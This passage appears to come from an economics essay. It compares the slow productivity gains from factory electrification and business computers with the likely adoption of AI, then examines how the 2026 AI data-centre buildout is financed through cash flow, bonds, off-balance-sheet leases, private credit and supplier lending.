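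In other industries, electrified factories produced about 72% more per worker than unelectrified factories in the same industry and year. Allowing for size, capital, power and the share of women in the workforce reduces the gap to 48%. Following the same factories over time reduces it to 25%. Some of this drop may reflect the limits of old buildings, as Damron suggests, but some must come from productive factories being more likely to use electricity.

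The timing of adoption supports several explanations of the delay. Factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to use electricity than those more than 70 kilometres away, but factories 30 to 70 kilometres away were not. Steam-powered mills were about eight percentage points more likely than water-powered ones to electrify by the next report, probably because a mill with a water wheel had little to save on fuel. Of the 136 mills that entered the industry after 1919, 117 used electricity. Of the 19 that didn't, three had bought an old factory and five were in towns where no other mill had electricity.

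Damron's evidence on finance is weaker. In 1915, factories owned by corporations were 26 percentage points more likely to use electricity than those owned by individuals. He reads this as a sign of capital constraints, since a corporation can raise money from many shareholders. The gap shrinks to 9 points among factories in the same industry and to 3 points among factories with similar amounts of capital. The last figure may understate the effect of finance, because easy access to money is one reason a factory has a lot of capital. But firms with expensive plans also had more reason to incorporate, and data from a single year can't show which came first.

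### Was electricity a poor deal at first?

Factories may have waited because electricity was not yet worth much to them. ETHW's *How They Won the Market Electric Motors in Competition with Steam Engines* points out that electricity could hardly compete on energy costs where steam was already established. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) argues that the net benefit was low for most potential users, but that those with cheap power gained quickly.

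They tested this with census data from 1890 to 1940 on 142 industries in 134 urban areas. Cheap electricity should have helped industries that used a lot of power, such as flour milling and ice-making, more than others, and only near a hydroelectric plant. So they measured how much power each industry needed in 1890, before motors were common, and whether each county's centre was within 70 kilometres of a plant.

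Suppose productivity grows by 30% near a power plant and 20% elsewhere in a power-intensive industry, and by 15% and 12% in an industry that needs little power. The power-intensive industry outpaces the other by 15 percentage points near the plant and by 8 elsewhere, so the estimated benefit of cheap power is 7 points. The comparison removes the effects of anything that helped one industry everywhere, such as a new invention, or all industries in one county, such as a good harbour.

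By 1900, being near a power plant raised output per worker in a power-intensive industry (75th percentile of power use) by about 4% relative to a less demanding one (25th percentile). This gap did not exist in 1880. It grew to about 11% by 1920 and stayed there until 1940. When Fiszbein and colleagues ignored location and compared only industries, they found no clear gain until 1930. The same data therefore show both David's long delay and a much quicker response in places with cheap power.

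They conclude that the main barrier was expensive or unavailable electricity rather than the need to reorganise. Within about ten years of electricity's arrival, industries that used a lot of power and were near the power plants had more machinery per worker, a wider range of occupations and a smaller share of skilled craftsmen, so firms could evidently change how they worked once they had a reason to.

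The size of the effect is less convincing. Combined with the figures on electricity use, the 1920 result implies that a 1% increase in electric power relative to output raised productivity by 1.5%. If so, doubling that ratio would nearly triple output per worker. The study probably underestimates how much more electricity these industries used near the plants, or hydropower helped them in some other way. The map of plants also dates from 1912, so some plants may have opened where industries that used a lot of power were already doing well. With a list of plants from 1900, the results are much noisier, though a gain still appears by 1920.

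The role of prices is also a puzzle, because expensive electricity should not have put off an owner who expected large gains from electric drive. If energy was at most 3% of a factory's costs, doubling its price would have raised total costs by at most 3%, much less than the 10% gain that Damron finds. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works claimed that he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power.

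Few owners probably expected large gains from electrification. Before about 1905, most factories could not buy machines designed for motors or advice from anyone who had built an electric factory, so the likely gain was closer to the saving on coal. Where no utility operated, a factory also had to pay for its own power plant. For a small manufacturer in that position, low benefits, the slow spread of the grid and a shortage of finance were largely the same problem.

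The finding of rapid gains is also consistent with slow reorganisation. More than half of the eventual 11% came after 1900, and the gap kept growing for two decades in places that had cheap power early. Some of that growth came from more factories adopting electricity, but some may have come from owners still learning how to use it.

### What each explanation would mean for AI

If the slow growth of the grid caused most of the delay, electrification gives little reason to expect AI to spread slowly. A power company had to run a line to each factory, whereas a firm with an internet connection can use a new model on the day of its release. A shortage of data-centre capacity could still raise prices or force suppliers to ration use, but it would affect customers wherever they are. Organisations that can't let their data leave the building, such as some hospitals and defence contractors, are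 the closest equivalent to factories far from a dam, because they have to run their own equipment.

Low early benefits would make the number of years since ChatGPT's release a poor guide to future adoption. Adoption would depend on whether AI can do a particular job well enough, at a low enough price, to be worth the trouble. It could stay low in an industry for years and then rise quickly once AI passed that point. Models are improving much faster than motors did, so the wait could be short, although in some kinds of work AI might never reach that point.

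Reorganisation is the explanation that best supports forecasts of a long delay. Better models would lead more people to use AI but do little for productivity until firms redesigned their work. Most American firms that used AI last winter had changed nothing else about their business, much like the mill in Taftville that kept its shafts. The gains should appear first in new firms and in departments that managers have rebuilt around AI. But the delay could be shorter this time, because AI can already do some of the programming that integration requires, whereas a motor could not help anyone plan a factory.

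If finance was the main obstacle to electrification, a credit squeeze would slow AI adoption even while the models kept improving. Suppliers could speed adoption by paying for part of the integration, as Detroit Edison did with motors. This explanation has the least direct support in the American evidence, and it applies mainly to AI adopters that have expensive integration work to finance.

The horsepower figures suggest that different obstacles mattered at different times. Poor electricity supply and the low benefits of switching probably explain much of the delay before 1910, and neither is a good parallel for AI. The later delay, when owners kept steam plants that still worked and learned to lay out electric ones, more closely resembles the situation of firms with old software and settled routines. A forecast based only on this later delay would put the lag for AI nearer to fifteen years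 than forty, and mainly in established firms.

### How far one case can take a forecast

Electrification shows that a technology can have little visible effect on productivity for decades and still have a large one later. It doesn't show how often this happens, because people chose the case knowing how it ended. Technologies whose disappointing early results never improved are rarely used as comparisons.

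The length of the delay also depends on when you start counting. Electric motors supplied half of factory power by about 1919. That was 38 years after the first power stations, which David uses as his starting point, 27 years after the manufacturer Westinghouse began to sell the alternating-current motors that later became standard, and only about five years after utilities' prices began to fall. Anyone forecasting AI adoption has to make the same choice, and could start with ChatGPT or with the first agents that could do a day's work unaided.

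Britain's history points to regulation and a stock-market crash, more than factory layouts, as causes of slow electrification. *The False Start*, a study of British electrification in the 1880s, finds that an 1882 law discouraged investment in electric lighting, though it did not deter every entrepreneur. Little money went into the industry after the crash that same year, and more of it went into supplying electricity than into developing equipment. When electrification began in earnest, after the law was amended in 1888, Britain had few engineering firms able to support it, and progress was slow and expensive.

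## Computers and the internet, 1970 to 2005

Paul David wrote his 1990 article about electric motors to explain a puzzle about computers. David's *Understanding the Digital Economy's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* describes how, in forty years, computers went from large machines tended by specialists in air-conditioned rooms to everyday equipment on secretaries' desks. American companies spent billions of dollars on them, but output per hour grew more slowly than before. In a 1987 book review, the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Economists call this the productivity paradox, and they have offered three main explanations.

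### Too few computers to matter

Oliner and Sichel (1994), in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited*, argued that there was hardly any paradox, because computers were still a tiny part of the economy. They used growth accounting, which divides the growth of output among its sources. The contribution of computers is

contribution = computers' share of income × growth rate of the stock of computers

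Computers' share of income is what they earn for their owners, divided by the value of everything businesses produce. Nobody observes these earnings directly, so economists assume that a computer earns just enough to justify buying it. *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (Oliner and Sichel, 2000) estimates that a personal computer in 1997 had to earn 68% of its value in a year. For $1,000 of computers, that is $680, of which about $300 covers depreciation, $340 covers the fall in computer prices, and only $40 is a real return to the owner.

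Even at such high rates, computers contributed little to overall growth. They made up 2% of the value of American business equipment and buildings in 1993. In the first half of the 1990s they earned about 1.4% of business income, and the stock of computers grew by 17% a year. They therefore added 0.014 × 17, or about 0.24 percentage points, to annual growth. The 1994 estimate for 1970 to 1992 is 0.16 points, which is easy to miss when output grows by around 3% a year.

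The method assumes that computers earn the same return as other capital, so it can't show whether they earn more. Oliner and Sichel therefore also tried much higher returns, and separately assumed that computers produced a lot of output that the statistics missed. Computers' estimated contribution to growth remained modest in both cases. Including software and the staff who ran the machines roughly doubled it.

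### Output that the statistics missed

The second explanation is that computers were more useful than the figures suggested. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* points out that much of firms' computer investment went into services, where output is hard to measure. For example, a cash machine lets a bank's customers withdraw money at midnight, but a count of withdrawals doesn't capture that convenience. *Estimating the Contribution of Computers to Productivity Growth* lists variety, speed of delivery and customised products as other benefits that official figures tend to miss.

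Poor measurement can explain a slowdown only if the error grows. If statisticians had missed half a percentage point of growth every year, both before and after computers arrived, measured growth would have been too low throughout but wouldn't have fallen. The error may have grown as services became a larger part of the economy, but the modest results of Oliner and Sichel's test suggest that computers account for only a small part of any increase.

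### Reorganisation took time

David's explanation was that firms needed years to reorganise around computers, as factories had with electric motors. The best evidence comes from *Computing Productivity* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2003), which studied 527 large American firms between 1987 and 1994. It compared growth in each firm's computer capital with growth in its output, over one year and over longer periods. Computers contributed about as much as expected from their cost over one year, and up to five times as much over five to seven years.

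If the benefit came only from the machines, a dollar of computers should contribute about the same over one year as over seven. The larger long-run effect suggests that firms were slowly adding something else, such as new procedures and skills. But random errors in the computer data would produce some of the same pattern, because they obscure a one-year change more than a seven-year one. And firms that prosper for seven years may buy more computers because they can afford them.

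This finding counts against the first explanation. A gain of five times 0.16, or 0.8 percentage points a year, would have been hard to overlook if it had applied to the whole economy. However, large firms may have gained more than others, and part of the gain only offset what they had spent on reorganising. Both explanations can be true if most of the economy had few computers and the firms with many were still learning to use them.

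### The revival after 1995 and its end

Annual growth in output per hour in American business outside farming then rose from about 1.6% in the first half of the 1990s to nearly 2.7% from 1996 to 1999. Oliner and Sichel attribute about two thirds of the increase to information technology. Almost half a percentage point came from giving workers more computers, software and communications equipment, and another quarter of a point came from greater efficiency in making computers and the chips inside them.

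In 1994, Oliner and Sichel wrote that rapid growth in computer purchases would probably not raise economic growth much, because computers would remain a small share of all capital. Business investment in computers, adjusted for quality, then more than quadrupled in four years. Their accounting was reasonable, but they couldn't use it to predict how much firms were about to buy.

Other economists doubted that computer users had gained much. Robert Gordon first concluded that computer manufacturing explained the entire improvement in trend productivity, and that the rest of the measured increase came from the business cycle and changes in how statisticians measured prices. With revised data, he estimated that the trend had improved by 0.5 points. Computer manufacturing explained 0.3 of those points, leaving 0.2 that could have come from gains elsewhere.

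Michael Kiley calculated that computers had reduced growth since the mid-1970s, because installing so many of them disrupted firms' normal work. He expected them to add about half a percentage point a year to growth once the investment boom ended. Oliner and Sichel replied that computers need constant support even when a firm has had them for years, so the costs wouldn't fall away as Kiley assumed.

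The revival in productivity growth outlasted the dot-com boom. In a later update, Oliner and Sichel report that output per hour rose by 2% during 2001, much more than is usual in a recession. But the revival faded in the mid-2000s. In official figures, productivity growth averaged roughly 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 and about 1.3% over the next ten years. Kiley's argument fits the first few years after the boom better than the slowdown that followed.

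Growth accounting shows one way such a boost can end. If computers account for 1.65% of income, a stock that grows by 35% a year adds about 0.6 percentage points to growth, while one that grows by 10% adds less than 0.2. This contribution can fall even if firms use every machine they own. The earlier gain remains, though. After ten years of growth at 2.8% instead of 1.6%, output per hour is about 12% higher than it would have been. Aldasoro and colleagues likewise find little evidence that investment booms, including the one in the 1990s, lead to a sustained increase in GDP growth.

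### Co-invention

Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996), in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, examined what they call co-invention, the experiments and discoveries by which users make a technology valuable for their own purposes. When a computer maker invents a better machine, for example, an insurer still has to work out how to handle claims with it.

Bresnahan and Greenstein studied the replacement of mainframes, the large central computers that ran payrolls, bank accounts and reservations. The alternative, client/server computing, divided the work between desktop PCs and smaller shared machines that held the data. In the late 1980s, technologists expected a fairly quick change, since the new systems would be easier to use and modify. The study covered 12,545 American sites, mostly corporate data centres, that had a mainframe in 1989, and tracked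 what each one installed and removed until the end of 1994.

Sites with complicated systems were the last to move off mainframes, even though they had the most complaints about them and the most to gain from switching. Sites that used computers mainly for scientific calculation moved first, because few other people's jobs depended on exactly how the programs worked. Bresnahan and Greenstein put about 20% of sites in an early group, mostly in industries based on science and engineering, and perhaps 45% in a late group that included banks, insurers and state and local government.

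They also tested the popular explanation that the delay came from IBM and other mainframe makers trapping their customers. Sites with close ties to their supplier did start later, but they were not clearly slower to remove their last mainframe. The programs that did delay that last step came from small independent software companies, many of which couldn't justify the cost of rewriting a product for a few customers.

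The other explanation was that computer departments obstructed change to protect their own jobs. At complex sites, a typical increase in the share of important software written in-house lengthened the expected wait for the first new server by 10 to 15 percent, but had no clear effect on when sites removed their last mainframe. A department that wanted to block the change would presumably have delayed that too, so Bresnahan and Greenstein think it more likely that these sites had more programs to rewrite.

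Few sites had removed their last mainframe by 1994, so there is little evidence about that stage. The study also infers from the nature of their work that complex sites had the most to gain, but doesn't measure the gain. Its evidence on the order in which sites began to switch is stronger. Hardware was historically only a fifth to a quarter of a data centre's budget, which helps to explain why cheaper machines alone didn't determine whether sites switched. Switching became easier as programming tools improved and more people learned to use them.

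### How much intangible capital came with each dollar of computers

Several studies have tried to put a value on the results of all this work. They start from a company's value on the stock market and estimate how much each kind of asset adds to it:

market value = a × computers + b × other equipment and buildings + c × other assets

The calculation also allows for differences between industries and years. If investors paid only for what appears in the accounts, *a* would be close to 1, but estimates are far higher. A working paper by Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Yang puts *a* above 5. *The Productivity J-Curve* uses 11.8, and the economist Robert Hall cited an estimate of 15 at a conference in 2002. Subtracting the dollar for the machine leaves about $4, $11 or $14 of intangible capital per dollar of computers.

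*Beyond computation*, by Brynjolfsson and Hitt, is in line with the lowest of these figures. It suggests that the total capital associated with computers, including intangibles, could be at least five times what the statistics record.

*Intangible Assets*, a working paper by Hitt, Yang and Brynjolfsson (2002), calls this intangible asset organisational capital. As evidence, it reports that computers raised a company's market value most when the company also organised work in certain ways. The result became stronger when the economists allowed for the possibility that high market values had led firms to buy computers.

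Share prices are an unreliable basis for estimating intangible capital. In *Remarks* (Hall, Lev and colleagues, 2005), Hall points out that in 1980 the securities of American companies were worth about half what the companies had invested. By the same reasoning, their intangible capital would have been negative. He also notes that a good business model can be worth much more than it cost to develop, so $11 of intangible value doesn't mean that a firm spent $11.

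Baruch Lev, an accounting professor, uses Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, to show that the gap between a company's market value and its accounts can reflect hype rather than intangible capital. The stock market valued Enron at $70 billion in 2000, but its financial reports for its last three years showed about $8 billion of investment in physical assets, no significant research, and at most $800 million of software.

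This problem affects the studies of computers less than it affects a calculation for the whole stock market, because the studies compare companies with one another and general optimism affects all of them. But the estimates would still be too high if investors were especially optimistic about companies with many computers. The evidence supports the claim that the hidden investment was several times the visible investment, but it does not show whether it was four times or eleven.

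### Electricity and information technology compared

Jovanovic and Rousseau date the electrical era from 1894, when the hydroelectric plant at Niagara Falls opened, and the era of information technology (IT) from 1971, when Intel invented the microprocessor. Each technology then supplied about 1% of the power or capital in the median industry. They compare what followed:

| | Electricity | Information technology |
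|---|---|---|
| Adoption by firms stopped accelerating | About 1905 | About 1997 |
| Adoption levelled off | About 1929 | Not by 2001 |
| Reach across industries | All industries adopted at much the same time | Above 5% of capital in the leading industries by 1975, little in some others until after 1985 |
| Reach among households | Nearly 70% after 35 years | Rising at about the same pace |
| Fall in price relative to consumer prices | About tenfold during the 20th century | About 10,000-fold from 1960 to 2000 |

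On these figures, electricity spread faster and more evenly, while IT improved far more. It is doubtful, however, that firms adopted electricity faster. Jovanovic and Rousseau measure electricity by its share of factory horsepower, which can approach 100%, and IT by its share of all capital, which can't. They also value computers from every year at 1996 prices. Because computers used to cost much more, this makes the early stock look tiny and the later growth look steep. Oliner and Sichel had warned that choosing a suitable base year could produce almost any share. At each year's own prices, computers' share of business capital rose from 0.8% in 1970 to 2.1% in 1990 and then paused.

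The household figures avoid this problem because they count homes. They suggest that computers spread no faster than electricity, even though their price fell far more. Jovanovic and Rousseau suspect that the main obstacle for computers was learning to use them, while for electricity it was getting a line to rural homes. The price of a kilowatt-hour also leaves out improvements in motors, so electricity improved more than the table implies.

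### What carries over to AI

| | Electric motors in factories | Business computers | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the adopter needs first | A power line or its own generator | Machines, and later networks | Usually only existing devices and an internet connection |
| How it pays | Buys motors and often a new building | Buys machines and employs specialists | Mostly rents by the month or by use |
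| Pace of improvement | Decades | Years | Months |
| Help with the adaptation | None | Programming tools | Can write software, tests and instructions |
| What stands in the way | Steam engines and shafts | Mainframes and in-house programs | Old databases and in-house programs |
| Who answers for mistakes | The adopter | The adopter | Usually still the adopter |

Existing networks and rented hardware probably explain much of why individual workers started using AI so quickly, but they matter less for the work that Bresnahan and Greenstein describe, because hardware was a small part of its cost.

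Rapid improvement in AI models makes more tasks worth handing over to them, but it also shortens the useful life of whatever a firm builds around a particular model. Client/server systems became easier to adopt partly because their technical standards stabilized. A bank that has to retest its procedures whenever its supplier replaces a model doesn't have that advantage.

The most important difference is that AI can do some of the adaptation itself. A small software company in 1993 couldn't afford to rewrite a specialised program for a few dozen customers. A coding agent could now make many such jobs affordable, which would weaken one of the obstacles that kept companies on mainframes. But co-invention also included redefining jobs and changing relationships with suppliers and customers, and an agent can only propose those changes.

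The late adopters in Bresnahan and Greenstein's study are a plausible guide to where AI will be slowest to take over central operations. Banks, insurers and governments still have old systems, and they are held responsible for wrong decisions about people's money and benefits, such as an insurance claim wrongly rejected by software. These organisations may well use chatbots early and heavily to draft letters while leaving their claims systems unchanged.

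Later adopters can learn from earlier ones. According to David and Wright, Japanese industry relied entirely on borrowed technology, yet by 1930 it had electrified more completely than American industry. Suppliers can apply what they learn from one AI project to the next customer's, if the two firms' problems are similar enough.

### Who bears the risk

The switch from buying to renting also changes who loses money if AI disappoints. Aldasoro and colleagues found that firms that used IT drove the boom of the 1990s, while firms that produce it drive the present one. By mid-2025, total US IT investment had reached 5% of GDP, above its 2000 peak.

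An insurer that bought $10 million of servers in 1999 and found little use for them would have borne the loss, while the manufacturer kept the money. An insurer that rents AI in 2026 can cancel, leaving the builder with chips and buildings it has already paid for or borrowed against. The risk of weak demand has therefore moved from thousands of users in many industries to a much smaller number of builders and their shareholders and lenders.

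The contrast is probably less sharp than it sounds. Telephone companies count as users of the network equipment they bought in the 1990s, but they were also building capacity for customers who might not come, as the telecom collapse showed.

Adopters still bear the risk of their own complementary investment. If each dollar spent on AI requires several dollars of reorganisation, as seems to have been true of computers, an adopter can lose far more than it paid for its subscription.

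## How the data centres are paid for

The research firm TrendForce forecasts that nine cloud companies building data centres will have capital expenditure of $957 billion in 2026, up 106% from 2025, according to Telecompaper. The nine are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. TrendForce expects their spending to rise another 60% in 2027, to more than $1.5 trillion, up from its previous forecast of a 50% rise.

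The companies' own figures broadly support the forecast for 2026. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, collects the results of the four largest, in billions of dollars:

| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Company's forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | About 220 |
| Google | 51.4 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | About 45 | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 135–145 |
| Total | 210 | 720–740 |

The four spent $515 billion in the first nine months, so they need to spend $205 billion to $225 billion in the last quarter, about as much as in the third. Chang (2026) calculates in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* that their total for the year will be nearly three times what it was two years ago. Oracle expects to spend another $90 billion to $95 billion in its financial year. That leaves roughly $120 billion to $150 billion of TrendForce's total for the four Chinese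 companies, a figure that is harder to check.

These totals are only a rough measure of AI investment. Amazon's figure includes warehouses, although most of the money goes to its cloud business. The totals also leave out many data centres that other companies build and the cloud companies rent.

None of the four plans to slow down. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four could spend a trillion dollars between them.

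### Cash from existing businesses

The large cloud companies, often called hyperscalers, used to pay for most of their investment from operating cash flow, the money a business brings in after its running costs. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) reports that five of them (Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and Google's parent company, Alphabet) had combined capital expenditure of over $400 billion in 2025, more than four times the 2020 total of about $97 billion. It projects more than $800 billion for 2026, which would exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time.

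A Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis paper, with data up to early 2026, found that data centre builders' investment nearly matched their operating cash flow, according to EconoTimes' *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (2026). The builders seem to have reached that point only this year. Chipmakers, which sell to the builders, still pay for their own expansion from cash.

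Amazon has the largest gap between the cash its businesses bring in and what it spends on property and equipment. In the quarter that ended in September, it brought in $42.4 billion and spent $77.3 billion, as Moltzen (2026) reports in *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge*. It had to cover the difference of about $35 billion from savings or investors. Alphabet was short by $9.1 billion, partly because it paid a European fine and bought a large inventory of chip systems to sell.

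The four largest builders' combined free cash flow, the money left after capital expenditure, fell to $62 billion in the year to September from $209 billion a year earlier.

In *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027*, Gibson (2026) reports that S&P Global Ratings, which grades companies' debt, forecasts negative free operating cash flow in both 2026 and 2027 at all six builders it examined, with no recovery until 2029. The six are Van Nieuwerburgh's five and SpaceX. In *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, Brill (2026), who manages bond investments at Invesco, expects hyperscalers' free cash flow to reach a low of about -$200 billion in 2027 and turn positive by 2029.

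The two forecasts agree partly because both assume that income will rise quickly while the growth of spending slows. In S&P's models, this generally happens in 2028. If the income comes later, builders will have to borrow for longer or build less.

### Bonds and shares

A company that sells bonds borrows from many investors at once, including pension funds and insurers. Hyperscalers raised just over $100 billion this way in 2025, according to BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). For 2026, Brill counts about $99 billion of bonds sold by Amazon, $80 billion by Alphabet, and $25 billion each by Meta and Oracle. He does not include Microsoft, which announced a $25 billion bond sale at the start of November, according to ServerNews' *Четыре крупнейших гиперскейлера займут ещё $131 млрд на развитие ИИ-инфраструктуры* (2026).

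The Federal Reserve uses a broader measure. Its November *Financial Stability Report*, which Lichtenberg (2026) summarises in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout*, found that borrowers of all kinds had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October, about five times the total for 2023. Such debt rose from less than 6% of nonfinancial companies' new investment-grade borrowing in 2023 to about 31% in 2026. Rating agencies consider investment-grade debt fairly safe.

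Lenders charge some builders much more than others. Moltzen reports that Microsoft is paying 6.15% on notes it sold this autumn. Meta is paying 7.35% and Oracle 8.65% on notes due in 2046. CoreWeave, a smaller company that rents out AI computing, sold bonds paying 9.67%, and their price has since fallen so far that a new buyer would earn 15% a year if CoreWeave repaid them in full.

The price of insurance against default shows the same ranking. At the end of November, an investor could protect $10 million of Oracle's debt for five years by paying about $1 million upfront and $100,000 a year. The same protection for CoreWeave's debt cost $2.3 million upfront and $500,000 a year, or $4.8 million in total if the company doesn't default during the five years. In July 2024, a buyer of protection on Oracle's debt received about $260,000 upfront.

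Older bonds matter far less than new borrowing. Moltzen points out that Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon must repay $9.5 billion of bonds in the first half of 2027, on which they pay between 1.2% and 3.3% interest. Refinancing all of it at rates five percentage points higher would add less than $500 million a year to their interest payments.

So much borrowing could also make credit more expensive for everyone else, including firms that want to finance their own AI projects. Brill sees no sign of this in the bond market so far. Investment-grade companies borrow at less than 0.8 percentage points above the US government's rate. But total yields are high compared with the past decade. Very few adopters are large enough to sell bonds, and the bond market is a poor guide to credit conditions for small firms that depend on banks.

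Builders can also sell new shares, which raises money they never have to repay. Existing shareholders dislike this because they then own a smaller part of the company. Aldasoro and colleagues add that AI share prices are volatile and that a company can sell new shares only when the market is receptive. Oracle has still sold $20 billion of shares and recently announced a sale of $10 billion more, alongside $10 billion of bonds. Selling shares may be the better choice for a company that already pays 8.65% on its debt.

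### Two data centres that Meta will rent

A hyperscaler can also rent a data centre that someone else has paid for. In the structure BIS describes, a separate company owns the site and borrows much of the money to build it. The hyperscaler owns a minority stake in that company, signs a long lease and often guarantees some of the investors' money.

Meta has taken a 20% share in two such projects, one in Louisiana and one in Texas. Fitzgerald gives the expected cost and the dates.

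1. **Raising the money.** The two projects should cost $41 billion in total. Meta provides 20%, or $8.2 billion, and outside investors have to find the other $32.8 billion. In the usual structure, this comes partly from co-owners and partly from private credit funds and insurers that lend to the separate company.
2. **Construction.** Meta pays no rent while the sites are being built. Its leases begin in 2028 in Texas and in 2029 in Louisiana.
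3. **Rent.** The rent repays the lenders and gives the owners a return. If the outside investors wanted 8% a year and their money back over 20 years, they would need about $3.3 billion a year, before any allowance for interest during construction.
4. **Leaving.** AI hardware lasts only four to six years, so a tenant prefers a short lease, but lenders want to know that they will get their money back if it leaves. The tenant can reassure them with a residual value guarantee, a promise to make up the difference if the property is worth less than an agreed amount at the end. Meta has given a guarantee of this kind for $28 billion, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026). If Meta gave up a property guaranteed at $28 billion that was then worth only $18 billion, it would owe $10 billion.

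The separate company owes the debt, so it doesn't appear on the hyperscaler's balance sheet. Once a lease begins, accounting rules require the tenant to record the rent it has committed to pay, but a short lease keeps that amount small. Shaping Tomorrow reports that companies have recorded no liability for the guarantees.

BIS calls these arrangements "shadow borrowing" because the obligations work much like debt. How closely they resemble debt depends on the guarantee. If Meta guaranteed nothing and could leave after four years, the outside investors would bear most of the risk that nobody else wants the buildings. If Meta guaranteed the full cost, the investors' funding would be very close to an ordinary loan to Meta.

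Companies can also raise cash by selling equipment and leasing it back. ServerNews reports that Amazon plans to sell $8 billion of AI chips to investors and immediately lease them back. This would give Amazon cash upfront while it continues to use the chips.

### What the balance sheets leave out

By the middle of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle had together signed leases worth more than $1 trillion that had not yet begun, according to the Federal Reserve figures in Lichtenberg's article. They had also made more than $2 trillion of other commitments, including guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, under which the buyer pays whether or not it uses what it ordered. Their ordinary debt is only around $800 billion.

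The total of more than $3 trillion is less alarming than it sounds, partly because it adds up payments due over many years without discounting the later ones to present value. The Federal Reserve warns that the figures are "not directly comparable" with debt. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) recalculates the total from the seven companies' filings. Most of it is their own leases and orders, and only about 4%, or roughly $120 billion, is guarantees for other companies.

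Many of these orders are also future capital expenditure. Alphabet alone had $924 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September. If part of that is for servers to be delivered in 2028, forecasts of its 2028 spending already include them, so adding the commitments to the forecasts would count those servers twice. The commitments do, however, make it harder for a builder to cut its spending if customers don't come.

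S&P is worried about obligations that the $3 trillion probably doesn't include. Mark Habib, who leads its work on digital infrastructure, described cases in which a hyperscaler effectively guarantees a large data centre or supports a smaller AI company. He said some of the resulting obligations may be missing from both company disclosures and the deals that S&P rates, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible* (2026). A total built from company filings would leave those out.

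Habib had no estimate of how large these obligations are, and S&P saw no need to change its ratings. His warning is still a good reason to treat published debt figures as minimums.

### Private credit

Private credit consists of loans that investment funds make directly, without a bank or a bond sale. A fund can negotiate terms to suit one project, for example by letting the borrower pay little until construction ends. Aldasoro and colleagues found that private credit funds' outstanding loans to AI-related companies had grown from almost nothing to more than $200 billion, or nearly 8% of all their lending. They estimate that the total could reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030.

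These lenders seem to regard AI companies as about as risky as other borrowers. AI companies pay an average of 6.2 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate, compared with 6.1 points for other borrowers. Their loans last about as long and are secured by collateral about as often. The main difference is that their loans are larger, averaging $169 million compared with $90 million for other borrowers.

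Share prices, on the other hand, imply that AI companies will earn extraordinary profits. Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that lenders may be underestimating the risks or shareholders may be overestimating future earnings.

Lenders and shareholders could also both be right. A lender gets back at most its loan plus interest, however successful the borrower becomes, while a shareholder's gains have no such limit. If a company has a 10% chance of becoming worth fifty times as much and a 90% chance of failing, its shares are worth a lot but its debt is very risky. The comparison also involves different companies, because the loan data cover many smaller firms in AI, data analysis and cloud software, while a few giants account for much of the value of AI shares.

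Since then, lenders have become more careful about the terms of new deals. Brill reports that credit investors increasingly want faster repayment, stronger leases and completed buildings instead of construction sites. This will make it hardest to finance new projects that don't yet have a strong tenant.

Banks are also exposed, partly through loans to the funds and the separate companies. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to the whole chain, according to Federal Reserve figures in EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). Shaping Tomorrow cites an estimate of about $220 billion from the international Financial Stability Board. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap, since the Federal Reserve counts lending to large technology firms and electricity companies as well as to data centres and private credit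 funds.

### Suppliers that finance their customers

In circular financing, a supplier or cloud company invests in a customer that commits to buy from it. The supplier may buy the customer's shares, lend it money or guarantee its debts. In a recent example reported by ServerNews, the chip company Broadcom lent the AI developer Anthropic $42 billion for infrastructure, including Broadcom's own chips.

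When Anthropic spends some of this money on those chips, Broadcom records a sale paid for with its own cash. Broadcom receives outside money only when Anthropic's customers pay for AI and Anthropic repays the loan. Until then, Broadcom's sales overstate how much the rest of the economy is paying for AI.

Nvidia, which makes most of its money from AI chips, has instead promised to pay up to $105 billion if tenants at a data-centre campus in Ohio become insolvent or fail to pay their rent. Cape Fear Advisors explain that this guarantee takes effect as each lease begins and then shrinks over 20 years, so Nvidia does not owe $105 billion today and may never pay anything. The guarantee makes the tenants' rent safer for lenders and helps to build a site that will need a great many chips.

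Such deals can make sense because a chipmaker knows better than a bank how useful its chips will be in three years and can more easily find another buyer for them. Detroit Edison did something similar when it lent motors to factories that would then buy its electricity.

If demand for AI falls, a chipmaker that lends to its customers can lose sales at the same time as those customers stop repaying their loans and the chips it accepted as security lose value. According to EconoTimes, the Federal Reserve also warns that large technology companies could lose much more in a downturn than their balance sheets suggest.

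### Paying the money back

Whatever the source of the money, investors expect to get it back with a return before the equipment wears out or becomes obsolete. The equal annual payment that achieves this is

payment = amount × r/(1 - (1 + r)^(-n))

Here r is the annual return that investors require and n is the number of years for which the equipment earns money. For the $957 billion that the nine companies are spending in 2026, the annual payments in billions of dollars are:

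| Useful life | At 8% | At 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 371 | 398 |
| 5 years | 240 | 265 |
| 6 years | 207 | 233 |

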